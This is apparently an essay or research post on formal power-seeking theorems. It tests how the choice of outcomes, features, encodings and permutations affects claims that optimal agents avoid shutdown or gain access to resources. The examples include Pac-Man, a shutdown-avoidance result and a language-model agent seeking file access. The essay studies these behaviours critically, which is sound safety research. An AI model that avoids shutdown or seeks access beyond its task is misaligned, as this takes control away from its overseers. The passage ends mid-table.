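Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem doesn't require features, and it covers limited sets of goals as long as permuted parameters stay within the set. Let D be any set of plausible goals, and suppose B contains n copies of A. Then B keeps its n-fold majority within D if each of the n permutations sends every A-favouring goal in D to another goal in D.

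The requirement is one-sided: each goal in D that favours A needs n plausible counterparts, but goals that favour B need none, so adding them to D never breaks it. The six Pac-Man goals with utilities 10, 5 and 0 have 63 non-empty subsets, and only the full set is closed under permutation. Yet 56 of the 63 contain at least as many goals that favour survival as goals that favour death, and 38 contain at least twice as many. Ruling out goals can still reverse the result, for example if only the two goals that favour death are plausible. Using fewer permutations on a fixed list of goals cannot reverse it.

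Turner's example from the strategy game StarCraft II shows how much can depend on which reward weights are plausible. An agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game against a fixed opponent. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as possible, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and is then indifferent to losing, and if they are all zero, it learns nothing.

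Permuting the weights never changes how many are positive, so no permutation connects these cases. The forecast that the agent will seek power depends on the judgement that designers will reward at least one resource. A commenter added that an agent with negative weights and a large enough starting stock might first cripple its opponent to prevent interference with its spending. Turner agreed that other games could create such incentives, so the effect of a negative weight also depends on the game.

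In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli consider rewards that depend on the keys, swords, torches and amulets in the player's inventory. A learner that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. One that explores three more rooms can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume the items have distinct positive weights and argue that a learner which stays must value the key above the sword, so swapping those two weights makes it leave to get the sword. A perfect optimiser would never stay under this assumption, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone. The argument again depends largely on the restriction to positive weights. With only negative weights, the best inventory would be empty, and swapping the weights would give the agent no reason to leave.

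### Closure in the theory of search

Closure under permutation also determines when a "no free lunch" theorem holds, meaning that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over some set of problems. These algorithms test points one at a time, never repeat a point, and learn about the problem only from the values they find. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that this equality holds for a finite set of equally likely problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, as Igel and Toussaint explain in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*.

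Suppose a searcher wants to find the outcome worth 10 in Pac-Man. Each outcome is worth 10 in two of the six goals, so it doesn't matter where the search begins. If we exclude (10, 5, 0) as implausible, death is worth 10 in only one of the remaining five goals, and the searcher should begin with a fruit. Removing that goal breaks the no-free-lunch result but strengthens the majority for survival from 4:2 to 4:1. The search theorem therefore fails whenever the set of goals isn't closed under permutation, but the effect on a retargetability theorem depends on which goals are missing.

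Closed sets are extremely rare. Igel and Toussaint show that each one is a union of complete orbits. With N outcomes and v possible values, the number of orbits is

M = (N + v − 1)! / (N! × (v − 1)!),

and the number of non-empty closed sets is 2ᴹ − 1. Three outcomes and three possible values give 27 goals in 10 orbits. Of the roughly 134 million non-empty sets of these goals, 1,023 are closed, or about one in 131,000. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of eight points, the formula gives a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper puts this fraction far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

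This count gives every possible set of goals equal weight, but people don't draw their goals from a random set, so the few closed sets could be the ones that matter in practice. Igel and Toussaint raise this worry and answer it with a result about neighbours. If some pairs of points are neighbours and others are not, some permutations will separate neighbours or bring distant points together. Suppose that every function in a set changes between neighbours by less than the largest difference between any two points of a function in the set. A permutation can then place two very different values side by side, which produces a function outside the set, so the set isn't closed. A set also isn't closed if every function in it has fewer local minima than a permutation could produce.

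Designers often give similar values to similar states, so this result is also relevant to goals. Suppose four outcomes lie in a row with death at one end, and a goal assigns them the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The plausible goals are those in which neighbouring outcomes differ in utility by no more than some limit.

| Largest difference allowed | Plausible goals | Favour survival | Favour death |
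|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no restriction) | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The tighter limit weakens the majority because an extreme value fits most easily at an end of the row, where it has only one neighbour. If death is second in the row, then under a limit of 2, ten goals favour survival and two favour death. So requiring gradual change doesn't settle the verdict until someone decides which outcomes resemble death.

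Turner's remark about simple rules has a precise counterpart in Streeter's *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold* (2003). Streeter considers the set of functions that programs of at most k bits can compute. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ such programs, so if a function in the set has at least 2ᵏ⁺¹ distinct rearrangements, some of them need a longer program and the set isn't closed under permutation. For example, a goal that gives 100 outcomes different values has 100! rearrangements, or about 2⁵²⁵. If a program of at most 523 bits can express that goal, some of its rearrangements need a longer program. With a million outcomes, the limit is about 2.3 megabytes.

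A set of simple goals can nevertheless be closed under permutation. Streeter notes Schumacher's example of "needle-in-the-haystack" functions, which single out one point. After any permutation, a goal of this kind still gives 1 to exactly one outcome and 0 to the rest. "Reach this state" is a natural way to set a task, and Turner and Tadepalli use such a goal when they move a reward of 1 from the first state of Montezuma's Revenge to the last. For single-target goals, we can again use every permutation, so splitting death into three possible targets changes the count as it did before.

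Closure is also not enough if some goals are more likely than others. Igel and Toussaint extend the theorem to unequal probabilities in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. As Streeter states the requirement, the values found so far must give no reason to expect a particular value at one untested point more than at another. Similarity between states usually gives such a reason.

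### Which swaps survive training?

Krakovna and Kramar swap the shutdown state with recurrent states, which is an example of one-sided closure. Many rearrangements of a training-compatible goal produce goals that aren't compatible with training, but these swaps always preserve compatibility because they don't change the rewards of states visited in training. With n suitable recurrent states, Krakovna and Kramar find that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

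Adding terminal states (those where the agent's run ends) that the agent can't reach doesn't reduce the factor of n that this result guarantees. The new states enlarge the orbits, but the same n swaps still turn each goal that favours shutdown into n different goals that favour avoiding it. A commenter claimed otherwise, saying that the result depends on the ratio of recurrent to terminal states. A thousand times as many terminal states would then make the agent a thousand times less retargetable, even if it couldn't reach the new ones. Terminal states that the agent can reach only by declining to shut down don't reduce the factor either, because the theorem compares a single shutdown action with all the other actions together.

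The commenter is right about a case that the theorem doesn't cover. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the shutdown action always leads to one terminal state. Suppose instead that the agent can choose among T shutdown states, none of which it visited in training. As in the paper, rewards are never negative, and the reward of a suitable recurrent state counts more than once. Shutting down can then be strictly best only if the highest reward among the T shutdown states and the n suitable recurrent states belongs to a shutdown state. This happens in at most T/(T + n) of the arrangements. The guaranteed factor is therefore n/T, which is inversely proportional to the number of shutdown states.

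A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a weaker tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent chooses among three shutdown states and one recurrent state whose reward counts ten times. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, shutting down is worth at most 4 and the recurrent state at least 10, so the agent avoids shutdown under every permutation. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, it shuts down in the three arrangements that give the 1 to a shutdown state and avoids shutdown in the other. The guarantee has to cover both orbits, so its factor can be at most 1/3, the ratio of avoiding shutdown to shutting down in the second orbit.

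Feature-based rewards allow fewer swaps than the proof assumes. Suppose the shutdown state displays a star, two suitable recurrent states display circles, and a third displays a triangle. If each state has its own reward, the shutdown state's reward can be swapped with any of the other three, which guarantees that at least three-quarters of the reward function's permutations favor avoiding shutdown. If the reward depends only on the shape and training has fixed the triangle's weight, the only remaining swap is between the star's weight and the weight shared by the two circles, so the guarantee falls to one half. If training has also fixed the star's weight, no swap can change the value of shutting down.

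Defining goals by features can also make different swaps available. In CoinRun, suppose an agent's reward has one weight for reaching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level. The two always coincided in training, so the training data determine only the sum of the weights. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the data equally well, and swapping them is admissible. For feature-based goals, the modeller therefore has to consider which features always occurred together in training, as well as which states the agent never visited.

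### Splitting the features

Basing rewards on features solves part of the original problem. If three death screens have the same features, every feature-based reward function assigns them the same value, so the agent gains nothing from being able to choose among them.

Realistic limits on goals also help with Thorstad's example, in which adding blackmail and murder to a list of possible crimes raised the share of permutations that favour a crime to three-quarters. Suppose value depends on two features, help and harm. Helping the old lady scores 1 for help, while robbery, blackmail and murder score 1, 1.5 and 5 for harm. Weights of 1 for help and −100 for harm reproduce Thorstad's values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Swapping the weights produces a goal that favours murder, so half of the permutations of the weights favour a crime, however many crimes are on the list.

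One half is still a poor forecast of what an ordinary person would do. Thorstad objects that the person could not easily have ended up with permuted values, and this objection applies equally to the swapped weights. To exclude the swap, a modeller needs to know that the person gives harm a negative weight. That fact and the sign of the other weight determine the choice, so the modeller doesn't need to count permutations.

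The modeller can also split and merge features as freely as outcomes. Replacing "alive" with "alive indoors" and "alive outdoors" changes the one-to-one result to two to one for survival. Then replacing "dead" with three causes of death makes it three to two for death. If each ending has exactly one feature, and the agent can choose among m features by dying and k by surviving, survival's share for distinct weights is again k/(m + k). Ignoring an agent's moves but not its observations was also a choice of features, and it turned a tie between histories into an enormous majority for survival.

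Turner thinks the ways people specify objectives are expressive enough for the closure condition to hold in the appropriate situations. That is plausible for tasks that name a single target, but the StarCraft and coordinate examples show that whether the condition holds depends on the family of weights. The question doesn't arise for Tarsney's invariant distributions, because they represent complete ignorance of an agent's final goals. Someone who knows that a designer wrote the goal in terms of four inventory items can no longer justify treating all outcomes alike by complete ignorance, and would still need a reason to treat the four items alike.

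A reward program shows which features its designer used, so the modeller doesn't have to invent the list. But the program contains only one set of weights. An orbit consists of the other weights the designer might have chosen, and the modeller can't tell from the program alone which of those were realistic.

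## Does the agent's design fix the right description?

Besides the reward, an agent's design includes the format of the information it receives and the commands it issues. Turner looks for the list of outcomes in that format.

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but rejected this view in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. Engineers who build an agent must choose encodings for its input, such as camera images or game screens, and its output, such as numbers that control its motors. If the agent's next observation depends only on its current observation and output, then the observations are the states and the outputs are the actions. The world determines how each action leads from one state to the next, so the modeller has nothing left to choose.

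### Five googolplex ghosts

Turner applies this argument to an extreme redescription of Pac-Man, in which the screen that appears when the red ghost catches the player is really 5 googolplex different terminal states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.) Turner accepts that optimal policies would then tend to make the player die immediately, because death would lead to so many terminal states. But the redescription makes a factual claim about the agent's encoding, and that claim is false. It also implies that someone could in theory specify reward functions that distinguish all the variants.

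A frame of an Atari game carries far too little information to distinguish 5 googolplex states. It has 160 × 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, or 7 bits each, so it carries at most 33,600 × 7 = 235,200 bits, enough for about 10⁷⁰⁸⁰² different pictures. Distinguishing 5 googolplex states would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

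Smaller numbers are harder to dismiss without looking at the input. In Turner's version of the game, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so dying after eating 50 dots leads to a different state from dying after eating none. Being caught by the red ghost immediately is one outcome, but being caught later covers many, and these count in favour of going right. The majority against dying immediately therefore includes later deaths.

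The reduced game with a cherry and an apple shows how the input matters. Here are three agents that play it with different inputs:

| What the agent receives | Death outcomes | Survival outcomes | Share that favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| A signal for alive or dead | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The console's memory, with a timer that stops at death | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

In the last row, the timer resets to zero when Pac-Man eats a fruit, and the agent can stop it at any of four values by choosing when to die. The shares follow from the same formula as before. Turner adds that we can find out which row applies by reading the agent's code.

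### Who chooses the interface?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi agreed that the interface and the world together largely determine the model, but replied that the subjectivity then lies in the choice of interface. For example, Pac-Man's states could be the start, the red ghost and a single "live happily ever after" state that replaces everything to the right. Going right would then no longer be power-seeking, because each side would have one outcome.

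Shimi suggested that simplicity and performance both limit the choice of model. A simple, usable model has few states and actions, but the agent needs enough of them to handle subtle cases and perform well. The three-state Pac-Man has too few, and a model that includes the blog nobody reads has more than it needs. Shimi doubted that any one encoding balances the two perfectly, but thought that models near an acceptable compromise would lead to mostly the same conclusions about power-seeking.

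Turner answered that the encoding doesn't have to be unique, because the prediction is about the agents that people actually build. A forecaster starts with the environment, considers the encodings that engineers might supply, and gives each one a distribution over the goals that such an agent might have. If *e* stands for an encoding, the forecast is

P(survival) = the sum over all encodings of P(e) × P(survival | e).

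For example, suppose engineers use the screen with probability 0.7, the alive-or-dead signal with probability 0.2 and the console's memory with probability 0.1. If the goals under each encoding have an invariant distribution, the agent survives with probability 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.6. This is an ordinary probability rather than a majority within a single orbit, because the three agents' goals assign values to different lists.

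Shimi also argued that if people could learn the right encoding only by watching what optimal agents do, the theory would be useless for avoiding dangerous agents, because someone would have to run them first. Turner replied that running them is unnecessary because the encodings and the dynamics are available in advance. This seems right for a program whose input format someone has written down.

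Turner's reply answers the objection that the description is subjective, but only for agents that already exist. The designer's choice may have been arbitrary, but for the modeller it is a fact, like the number of ghosts. For agents that nobody has built yet, the modeller must estimate P(e), and Shimi's two pressures are a sensible place to start. Turner also found it plausible, but did not claim, that different encodings make little difference in practice, and the three agents in the table show that this needs evidence.

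### Encodings that suit a goal

The trade-off between simplicity and performance has a mathematical form. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, measures the simplicity of an encoding by the information it keeps, in bits, and its cost by the distortion it causes, meaning how far it confuses situations that differ in value for planning. Leaving the actions aside, the best encoding minimises

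(bits kept about the state) + β × (average distortion).

A small β gives a coarse encoding and a large β a fine one.

Suppose the three endings in Pac-Man are equally common and a designer must decide whether to merge the two fruits. Keeping all three endings apart takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Merging the fruits reduces this by exactly 2/3 of a bit, to about 0.92 bits. If the merged state stands for a cherry, the apple's encoded value is off by *d*, the difference between the fruits' values. The apple occurs a third of the time, so the average distortion is *d*/3. Merging is better when 2/3 is greater than β × *d*/3, or when β × *d* is less than 2.

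This makes the encoding depend on the goal. With β = 0.3, a designer merges the fruits if their values differ by less than about 6.7. Applied to the six goals with utilities 10, 5 and 0, the rule gives the following result:

| Encoding | Goals for which it is better | Favour survival | Favour death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits separate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fruits merged | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the six goals still favour survival overall. But a modeller might inspect an agent, find three separate endings and apply the full group of permutations. The modeller would then forecast survival with probability 2/3, even though every goal that leads to this encoding favours survival. This forecast ignores the evidence that the encoding gives about the goal. Turner's procedure allows for that evidence by giving each encoding its own distribution over goals, but that distribution need not be invariant under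 permutations of the encoded outcomes.

The value of β remains open. Rosas proposes that a learner should start with a coarse encoding and refine it once the learning error is as small as the error the encoding causes. This rule determines when to add detail during learning, but the designer still has to decide how much detail to add for the sake of accuracy.

### Could the dynamics alone fix the states?

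A modeller could try to derive the states from how the world works, without relying on designers. The standard tool for merging states that behave alike is bisimulation, which Robin Milner and David Park introduced around 1980 for systems without probabilities or rewards. Later work extended it to decision processes that have both, as *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes.

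A bisimulation sorts states into classes. Two states may share a class only if, for every action,

1. both states give the same immediate reward, and
2. both states have the same total probability of leading into each class.

The coarsest sorting that meets these conditions ignores every difference that could never affect the agent's rewards. For instance, three death screens that give the same reward forever form one class, so splitting death into three screens has no effect.

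Bisimulation classes depend on the reward, which is a problem for a retargetability theorem. Suppose that each of the five endings, once reached, repeats forever. If the three death screens are worth 10, 5 and 5, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, then two of the death screens fall into the same class as the cherry. Outcome sets A and B now overlap, and the class can't be assigned to just one of them. If all five values are distinct, no endings merge. The theorem compares many reward functions on one list of outcomes, but bisimulation gives different lists for different members of the same orbit.

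Dropping the first condition makes the classes independent of the reward, but they can become too coarse. If every state has the same actions, all the states can go into a single class. Every action then leads from every state into that class with probability 1, so the second condition holds and the coarsest sorting has just one class. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result for an agent that has so far received only zero rewards. Such an agent may merge all the states it has visited, and the merged state doesn't help it explore further.

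The result depends on which actions we assume Pac-Man has. Suppose a living Pac-Man can always press left or right, but a dead one can do nothing. From the start, left leads to the ghost and right leads to a room, where left gives the cherry and right gives the apple. After eating a fruit, Pac-Man stays where he is whatever he presses. The dead state differs from the others because it has no actions, and the start differs from the room because one of its actions leads to death. The room, the cherry and the apple merge into one state because no action in any of them leads to death. This gives Shimi's three-state Pac-Man, in which survival ties with death.

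Merging by symmetry removes even more. As Rosas explains, an MDP homomorphism may match an action in one state with a different action in another. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg or the left, depending on which one is planted. Suppose the agent chooses directly among three endings, each guaranteed by its own action. If rewards are ignored, any two endings can be swapped along with the actions that lead to them, so merging everything that can be swapped would leave one ending. Retargetability theorems use these same swaps to count goals, so there is nothing left to count once an abstraction has merged all the exchangeable outcomes.

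To get any further, the modeller must label the states. If the labels are the agent's observations, two states merge when they give the same observation now and the same probabilities of future observations, whatever the agent does. This combines bisimulation with Turner's proposal. For any reward that depends on observations, three death screens count as one outcome if their pictures are identical and as three if the pictures all differ.

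States could also be labelled by what the agent can control. Efroni and colleagues describe an agent that walks through a park beside a pond. Its camera picks up its own position, which it can change, and the movements of ducks, which it can't. With 10 positions and 1,000 arrangements of ducks there are 10,000 combinations, but a modeller who keeps only what the agent can affect is left with 10 states. This removes the ducks without reference to any reward, but it keeps the sheep-counting states of Dreamland and a log of the agent's own actions, because the agent controls both. It also isn't neutral about goals, since an agent might prefer to stop walking whenever the ducks are close, and the 10 states can't represent that preference.

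Bisimulation requires exact equality, so endings worth 10 and 9.99 count as different outcomes. Researchers therefore often replace it with a distance between states, but turning a distance back into a list of outcomes requires a threshold. If endings count as the same when their values differ by at most 0.1, an ending worth 9.9 matches both an ending worth 10 and one worth 9.8, but those two don't match each other. The modeller then has to decide which endings to group together.

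### When the input is a transcript

Pac-Man's screen doesn't show every move the player has made, but many language-model agents receive an input that records everything they have done. The model receives a text and continues it. A surrounding program carries out any commands in the new text, such as opening a file, adds the results and passes the longer text back to the model. If the program never deletes anything, each input contains all the agent's earlier outputs. With these inputs as states, each state is a history that only one other state could have led to directly, so the states form a tree.

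Here the action log is part of the agent's design, so including it is not an odd modelling choice. But the log normally stops when the surrounding program shuts the agent down. Suppose an agent's first command can end the run, keep the agent in a locked folder, or get it access to four files. Unless it ends the run, the agent then tries five times to read a file. In the locked folder, every attempt gets the same refusal. An outcome is whatever the model's input contains at the end.

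| What the final input contains | Run ended | Locked folder | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Results of commands only | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| The last two attempts, with results | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| A summary of which files the agent read | 1 | 1 | 15 |

(The summary also records whether the run ended early. The 15 outcomes are the non-empty sets of files that an agent could have read in five attempts.)

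With the full transcript, carrying on has a majority of 2,048 to 1 over ending the run, but access has no advantage over the locked folder, because an agent can type 1,024 different sequences of commands whether or not they work. If the input leaves out the agent's own commands, or reduces the whole run to a summary, access has a large majority. The files and commands are the same in all four rows, so whether the count favours gaining access depends on how the surrounding program manages the text.

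Truncation also breaks the condition that Turner's argument began with, that what the agent observes next depends only on its present input and action. Suppose an agent writes either "red" or "blue" in a file, and the program later drops that part of the transcript. The agent's present input is then the same in both cases, but opening the file will show a different word in each. The input format no longer supplies the whole model, so the modeller must add something, such as the contents of the disk. Turner expected the argument to carry over to agents that see only part of the state, but didn't work this out.

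One remedy is to apply bisimulation to histories, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) does. This groups two histories together if they give the same rewards and lead to matching futures under every action. The groups can serve as states without any loss of optimal control. For a goal that rewards guessing the word in the file, the "red" and "blue" histories fall into separate groups, as an ideal controller would need. The agent with the truncated input can't tell them apart until it opens the file, so the distinctions that matter for pursuing the goal differ from those the agent can respond to.

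Summaries make it unclear where the agent ends. If the language model writes its own summary, the summary looks like one of the agent's actions, and ten yes-or-no entries would give the model 1,024 summaries to choose from. If a separate program writes the summary, it looks like part of the environment. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that saying whether a system is an agent requires choosing one. A modeller could count the model alone as the agent, or the model together with the program around it. Reading the code would tell the modeller what each part does, but not which parts to call the agent.

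Even where the encoding fixes the list of transcripts, counting permutations of that list can give absurd forecasts. Suppose a model writes its answer one token (a piece of text) at a time, choosing from 100,000 tokens at each step, and can stop at any point up to a limit of N tokens. There are then 100,000 times as many answers of N tokens as of N − 1, so about 99.999% of all possible answers are as long as the limit permits. A model that maximised a utility function drawn uniformly from an orbit over these answers would almost always use all N tokens. The forecast fails because training doesn't treat all answers alike. It favours answers that end, so real models usually stop before the limit.

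### When the grader sees something else

A commenter on Turner's post suspected that the theory would be of little use whenever an agent's reward doesn't come through its sensors, and expected this to be the usual case in practice. Turner asked for a concrete example, and a coding agent whose grader runs hidden tests is one.

Suppose the agent can stop or submit its program, and for all it knows, the program is equally likely to pass or fail the hidden test. The agent learns the result only through its reward. Its own list of outcomes is "stopped" and "submitted", and since swapping their values turns each preference into its opposite, the two tie in every orbit. The grader's list is "stopped", "passed" and "failed". A maximiser values submitting at the average of the last two, which gives these counts:

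| Values on the grader's list | Permutations that favour submitting | Permutations that favour stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 10, 6, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Neither option has a majority in both orbits, because submitting is now a gamble and stopping is a certainty. The grader's extra information has replaced a guaranteed tie with no guarantee at all. A modeller could return to the agent's list by giving each transcript its expected reward,

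r(transcript) = the sum over hidden facts of P(fact | transcript) × R(transcript, fact),

but permuting these averages is not the same as permuting the grader's own rewards.

A grader can also have less information than the agent. If it checks only the final file, it gives the same reward to every transcript that produces that file. Thousands of transcripts then count as one outcome, much as states with the same features do under a feature-based reward.

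Which list is right depends on whose values the forecast is about. The grader's input limits what training can reward, and the agent's input limits what its behaviour can respond to, but the agent could still care about things outside its input. A person can want their grandchildren to do well after the person dies, and an agent that can infer facts about the world could similarly prefer that a distant computer keep running, even if it never sees that computer again. Turner noted when discussing the salesperson chatbot that the result for optimal policies does not address the risks from learned optimisers, which are trained systems that pursue goals of their own. A language-model agent might be such a system, in which case its input format would not be enough to determine which outcomes it distinguishes.

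### What an inspection can settle

An engineer can look up an existing agent's input format, the length of its context, the rule for shortening that context and the information that reaches the grader. The engineer can also check whether the text continues after the user has left, which settled the disagreement about the salesperson chatbot. These facts rule out the googolplex of ghosts, and they would also rule out describing a transcript-reading agent as if it saw only the results of its commands.

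An engineer could also experiment by changing one detail of a transcript many times and checking whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the agent's behaviour depends on that detail. If they don't, the detail may still matter in another situation, so the test is better at showing that two outcomes are distinct for the agent than at showing that they are the same.

A modeller can't determine by inspecting the agent whether an outcome should be an input, a whole history or a state of the world, where to draw the boundary around the agent, or how small a difference in value to ignore. A precise enough question can settle some of these choices. For example, someone who asks whether a particular agent will let its operators end a run can draw the boundary around everything the operators would switch off. Even then, the choice of permutations remains open, for the same reason that a reward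 program doesn't settle it.

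## Is there a general rule for choosing outcomes or symmetries?

A modeller can answer only some questions about an agent's outcomes from its code. For the rest, they might hope for a rule that applies to every agent, such as treating possibilities equally when the evidence doesn't distinguish them. Philosophers of probability have argued about such rules for more than a century, and much of that argument also applies to counting goals.

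### Equal ignorance, equal chances

The principle of indifference, which the economist J. M. Keynes named, gives alternatives equal probabilities if there is no known reason to favour one of them. It works well when a prize is behind one of three doors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates its main weakness with an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot. If equal ranges of length are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if equal ranges of volume are equally likely, the answer is 1/8. If equal ranges of face area are equally likely, the answer is 1/4, even though the cubes are the same in all three cases.

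The same problem arises with short finite lists. In *On Inductive Logic* (1945), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two ways of listing what might be true of some individuals. A state-description gives the properties of each individual by name, while a structure-description leaves out which individual is which. If each of two balls is either red or not, there are four state-descriptions but only three structure-descriptions (no red balls, one or two). The probability that both balls are red is therefore 1/4 if the state-descriptions are equally likely and 1/3 if the structure-descriptions are.

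Carnap chose equal weights for the structures because they allow learning from experience, not because of the principle of indifference, which he thought led to contradictions. If the first ball is red, equal weights for the states still give the second ball a probability of 1/2 of being red, while equal weights for the structures give it (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. After a hundred red balls in a row, the probability that the next ball is red is still 1/2 with equal weights for the states, but 101/102 with equal weights for the structures. Carnap rejected equal weights for the states because past experience would never influence expectations, and held that only the consequences of equal weights for the structures could justify choosing them.

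Physicists use both ways of counting, and a third. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. There are four arrangements if it matters which particle is which, three if it doesn't, and one if the particles also can't share a state. Nobody could have worked out from ignorance alone which count applies to which particles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, photons follow the second count, electrons the third, and no known particles the first.

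### What orbit counting assumes

Carnap's system is similar enough to orbit counting that comparing them shows which assumptions they share. Let the individuals be Pac-Man's three original endings, and let the property be having a utility of 1 instead of 0. The state-descriptions are then the eight possible goals. Two goals have the same structure if a permutation of the endings turns one into the other. The structures are therefore the four orbits, which contain one, three, three and one goals.

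Carnap assigned probabilities in two steps. The first gives equal weight to states with the same structure, because inductive logic should treat all individuals alike. Carnap found the reasons for this step compelling. The second divides the total weight among the structures. Carnap denied that indifference could justify equal shares in this step, because structures differ conspicuously in their logical features.

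A modeller needs only the first step to turn an orbit majority into a forecast. A maximiser that breaks ties at random survives with an average probability of 2/3 in each of the four orbits, so the forecast is the same whether the modeller gives equal weight to the eight goals, to the four orbits, or to neither.

Orbit counting also avoids one form of the cube problem. A modeller could draw each ending's utility uniformly between 0 and 1, or cube the utilities after drawing them. Cubing lowers the probability that a given utility exceeds 1/2 from 0.5 to about 0.21, but it doesn't change which ending has the highest utility. Orbit counting therefore gives the same result either way, as long as the agent chooses among outcomes that are certain.

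The weights of the orbits matter again when different orbits give different verdicts, as they do when chance picks one of three death screens. With utilities of 0 and 1, the average probability of death depends on how many of the five outcomes are worth 1:

| Outcomes worth 1 | Goals in the orbit | Average probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 10 | 3/10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 |
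| 4 | 5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/3 |

Weighting the 32 goals equally gives a 27% probability of death, and weighting the six orbits equally gives 31%. Other invariant distributions can give any probability from 10% to 60%.

Orbit counting unavoidably depends on the list of names. The statistician Terrence Fine objected that people who are ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about its subdivisions, yet applying indifference to each gives different probabilities. Splitting death into three screens reversed the conclusion for the same reason.

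### Jaynes and the random chord

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by applying it to whole problems instead of lists of outcomes. If a problem leaves some detail unstated, such as the units of measurement, two people who fill in that detail differently should still get the same answer. The modeller lists the changes that leave the problem equivalent and looks for a probability distribution that stays the same under all of them.

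Jaynes's test case was a problem that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed in the 1880s. Someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? Bertrand gave three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose its direction at random. A third of the directions give a long chord, so the answer is 1/3.
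- Choose the chord's distance from the centre at random. The chord is long if that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area of the circle. The midpoints of long chords fill a smaller circle with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through Jaynes's solution step by step. The problem doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes requires that none of them affect the answer. Let R be the radius and r the distance of the chord's midpoint from the centre. Because orientation doesn't matter, the density of midpoints can depend only on r. Because size doesn't matter, the midpoints that fall inside a smaller concentric circle must have the same distribution, after rescaling, as those in the full circle.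 This leaves densities of the form

f(r) = q × r^(q−2) / (2πR^q),

where q is a positive constant. Adding up this density over all distances below R/2 gives a probability of (1/2)^q for a long chord. Bertrand's second answer corresponds to q = 1 and the third to q = 2, while the first method doesn't fit the formula.

The value of q follows from requiring that the circle's position not matter. Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. A straw that crosses two overlapping circles of the same size makes a chord in each, and the chords in both circles must have the same distribution. This holds only if q = 1, which gives an answer of 1/2. Jaynes then threw real straws, and the results agreed with this answer.

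Drory objects that the mathematics only described a procedure that had already been chosen, throwing straws. Suppose instead that someone throws darts, each with a straw attached, and turns each straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves, the midpoint stays fixed and the chord changes, whereas with thrown straws the line stays fixed and the midpoint changes. For the distribution not to depend on the circle's position, the density of midpoints must then be constant, which gives q = 2 and an answer of 1/4.

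Drory derives 1/3 from symmetries with the same names, for chords made by standing a stick on the edge of the circle and letting it fall. In 700 trials the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (34%) were long. Jaynes's experiment is not evidence that 1/2 is the answer to Bertrand's question, because a different way of making chords supports a different answer just as well.

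Bertrand's wording may require much less than Jaynes thought. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference requires only that rotating the circle leave the distribution unchanged, and every answer from 0 to 1 fits that condition. For example, if the chords' directions are chosen evenly, all the chords are long when they lie R/4 from the centre, and none are long when they lie 3R/4 from it.

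The philosopher Nicholas Shackel argues that Jaynes's symmetry requirement does not resolve Bertrand's paradox. Shackel also rejects "meta-indifference", which would apply indifference at a higher level. One version might average over the methods of drawing a chord. Bertrand's three answers average 13/36, but adding a fourth method could change that.

A defender of the principle of indifference can accept all this and stop expecting different descriptions to give the same probabilities. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox as a proof that relabelling the events in such problems doesn't always preserve their probabilities. On this view, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 are correct answers to different questions. This removes the paradox, but it also means that a modeller can't use indifference to choose which question to ask.

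### Three ways to draw a goal

Pac-Man with three death screens raises a version of the chord problem. Suppose a designer wants to give a random goal to an agent that can choose any of the five endings.

| What the designer draws a value for | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
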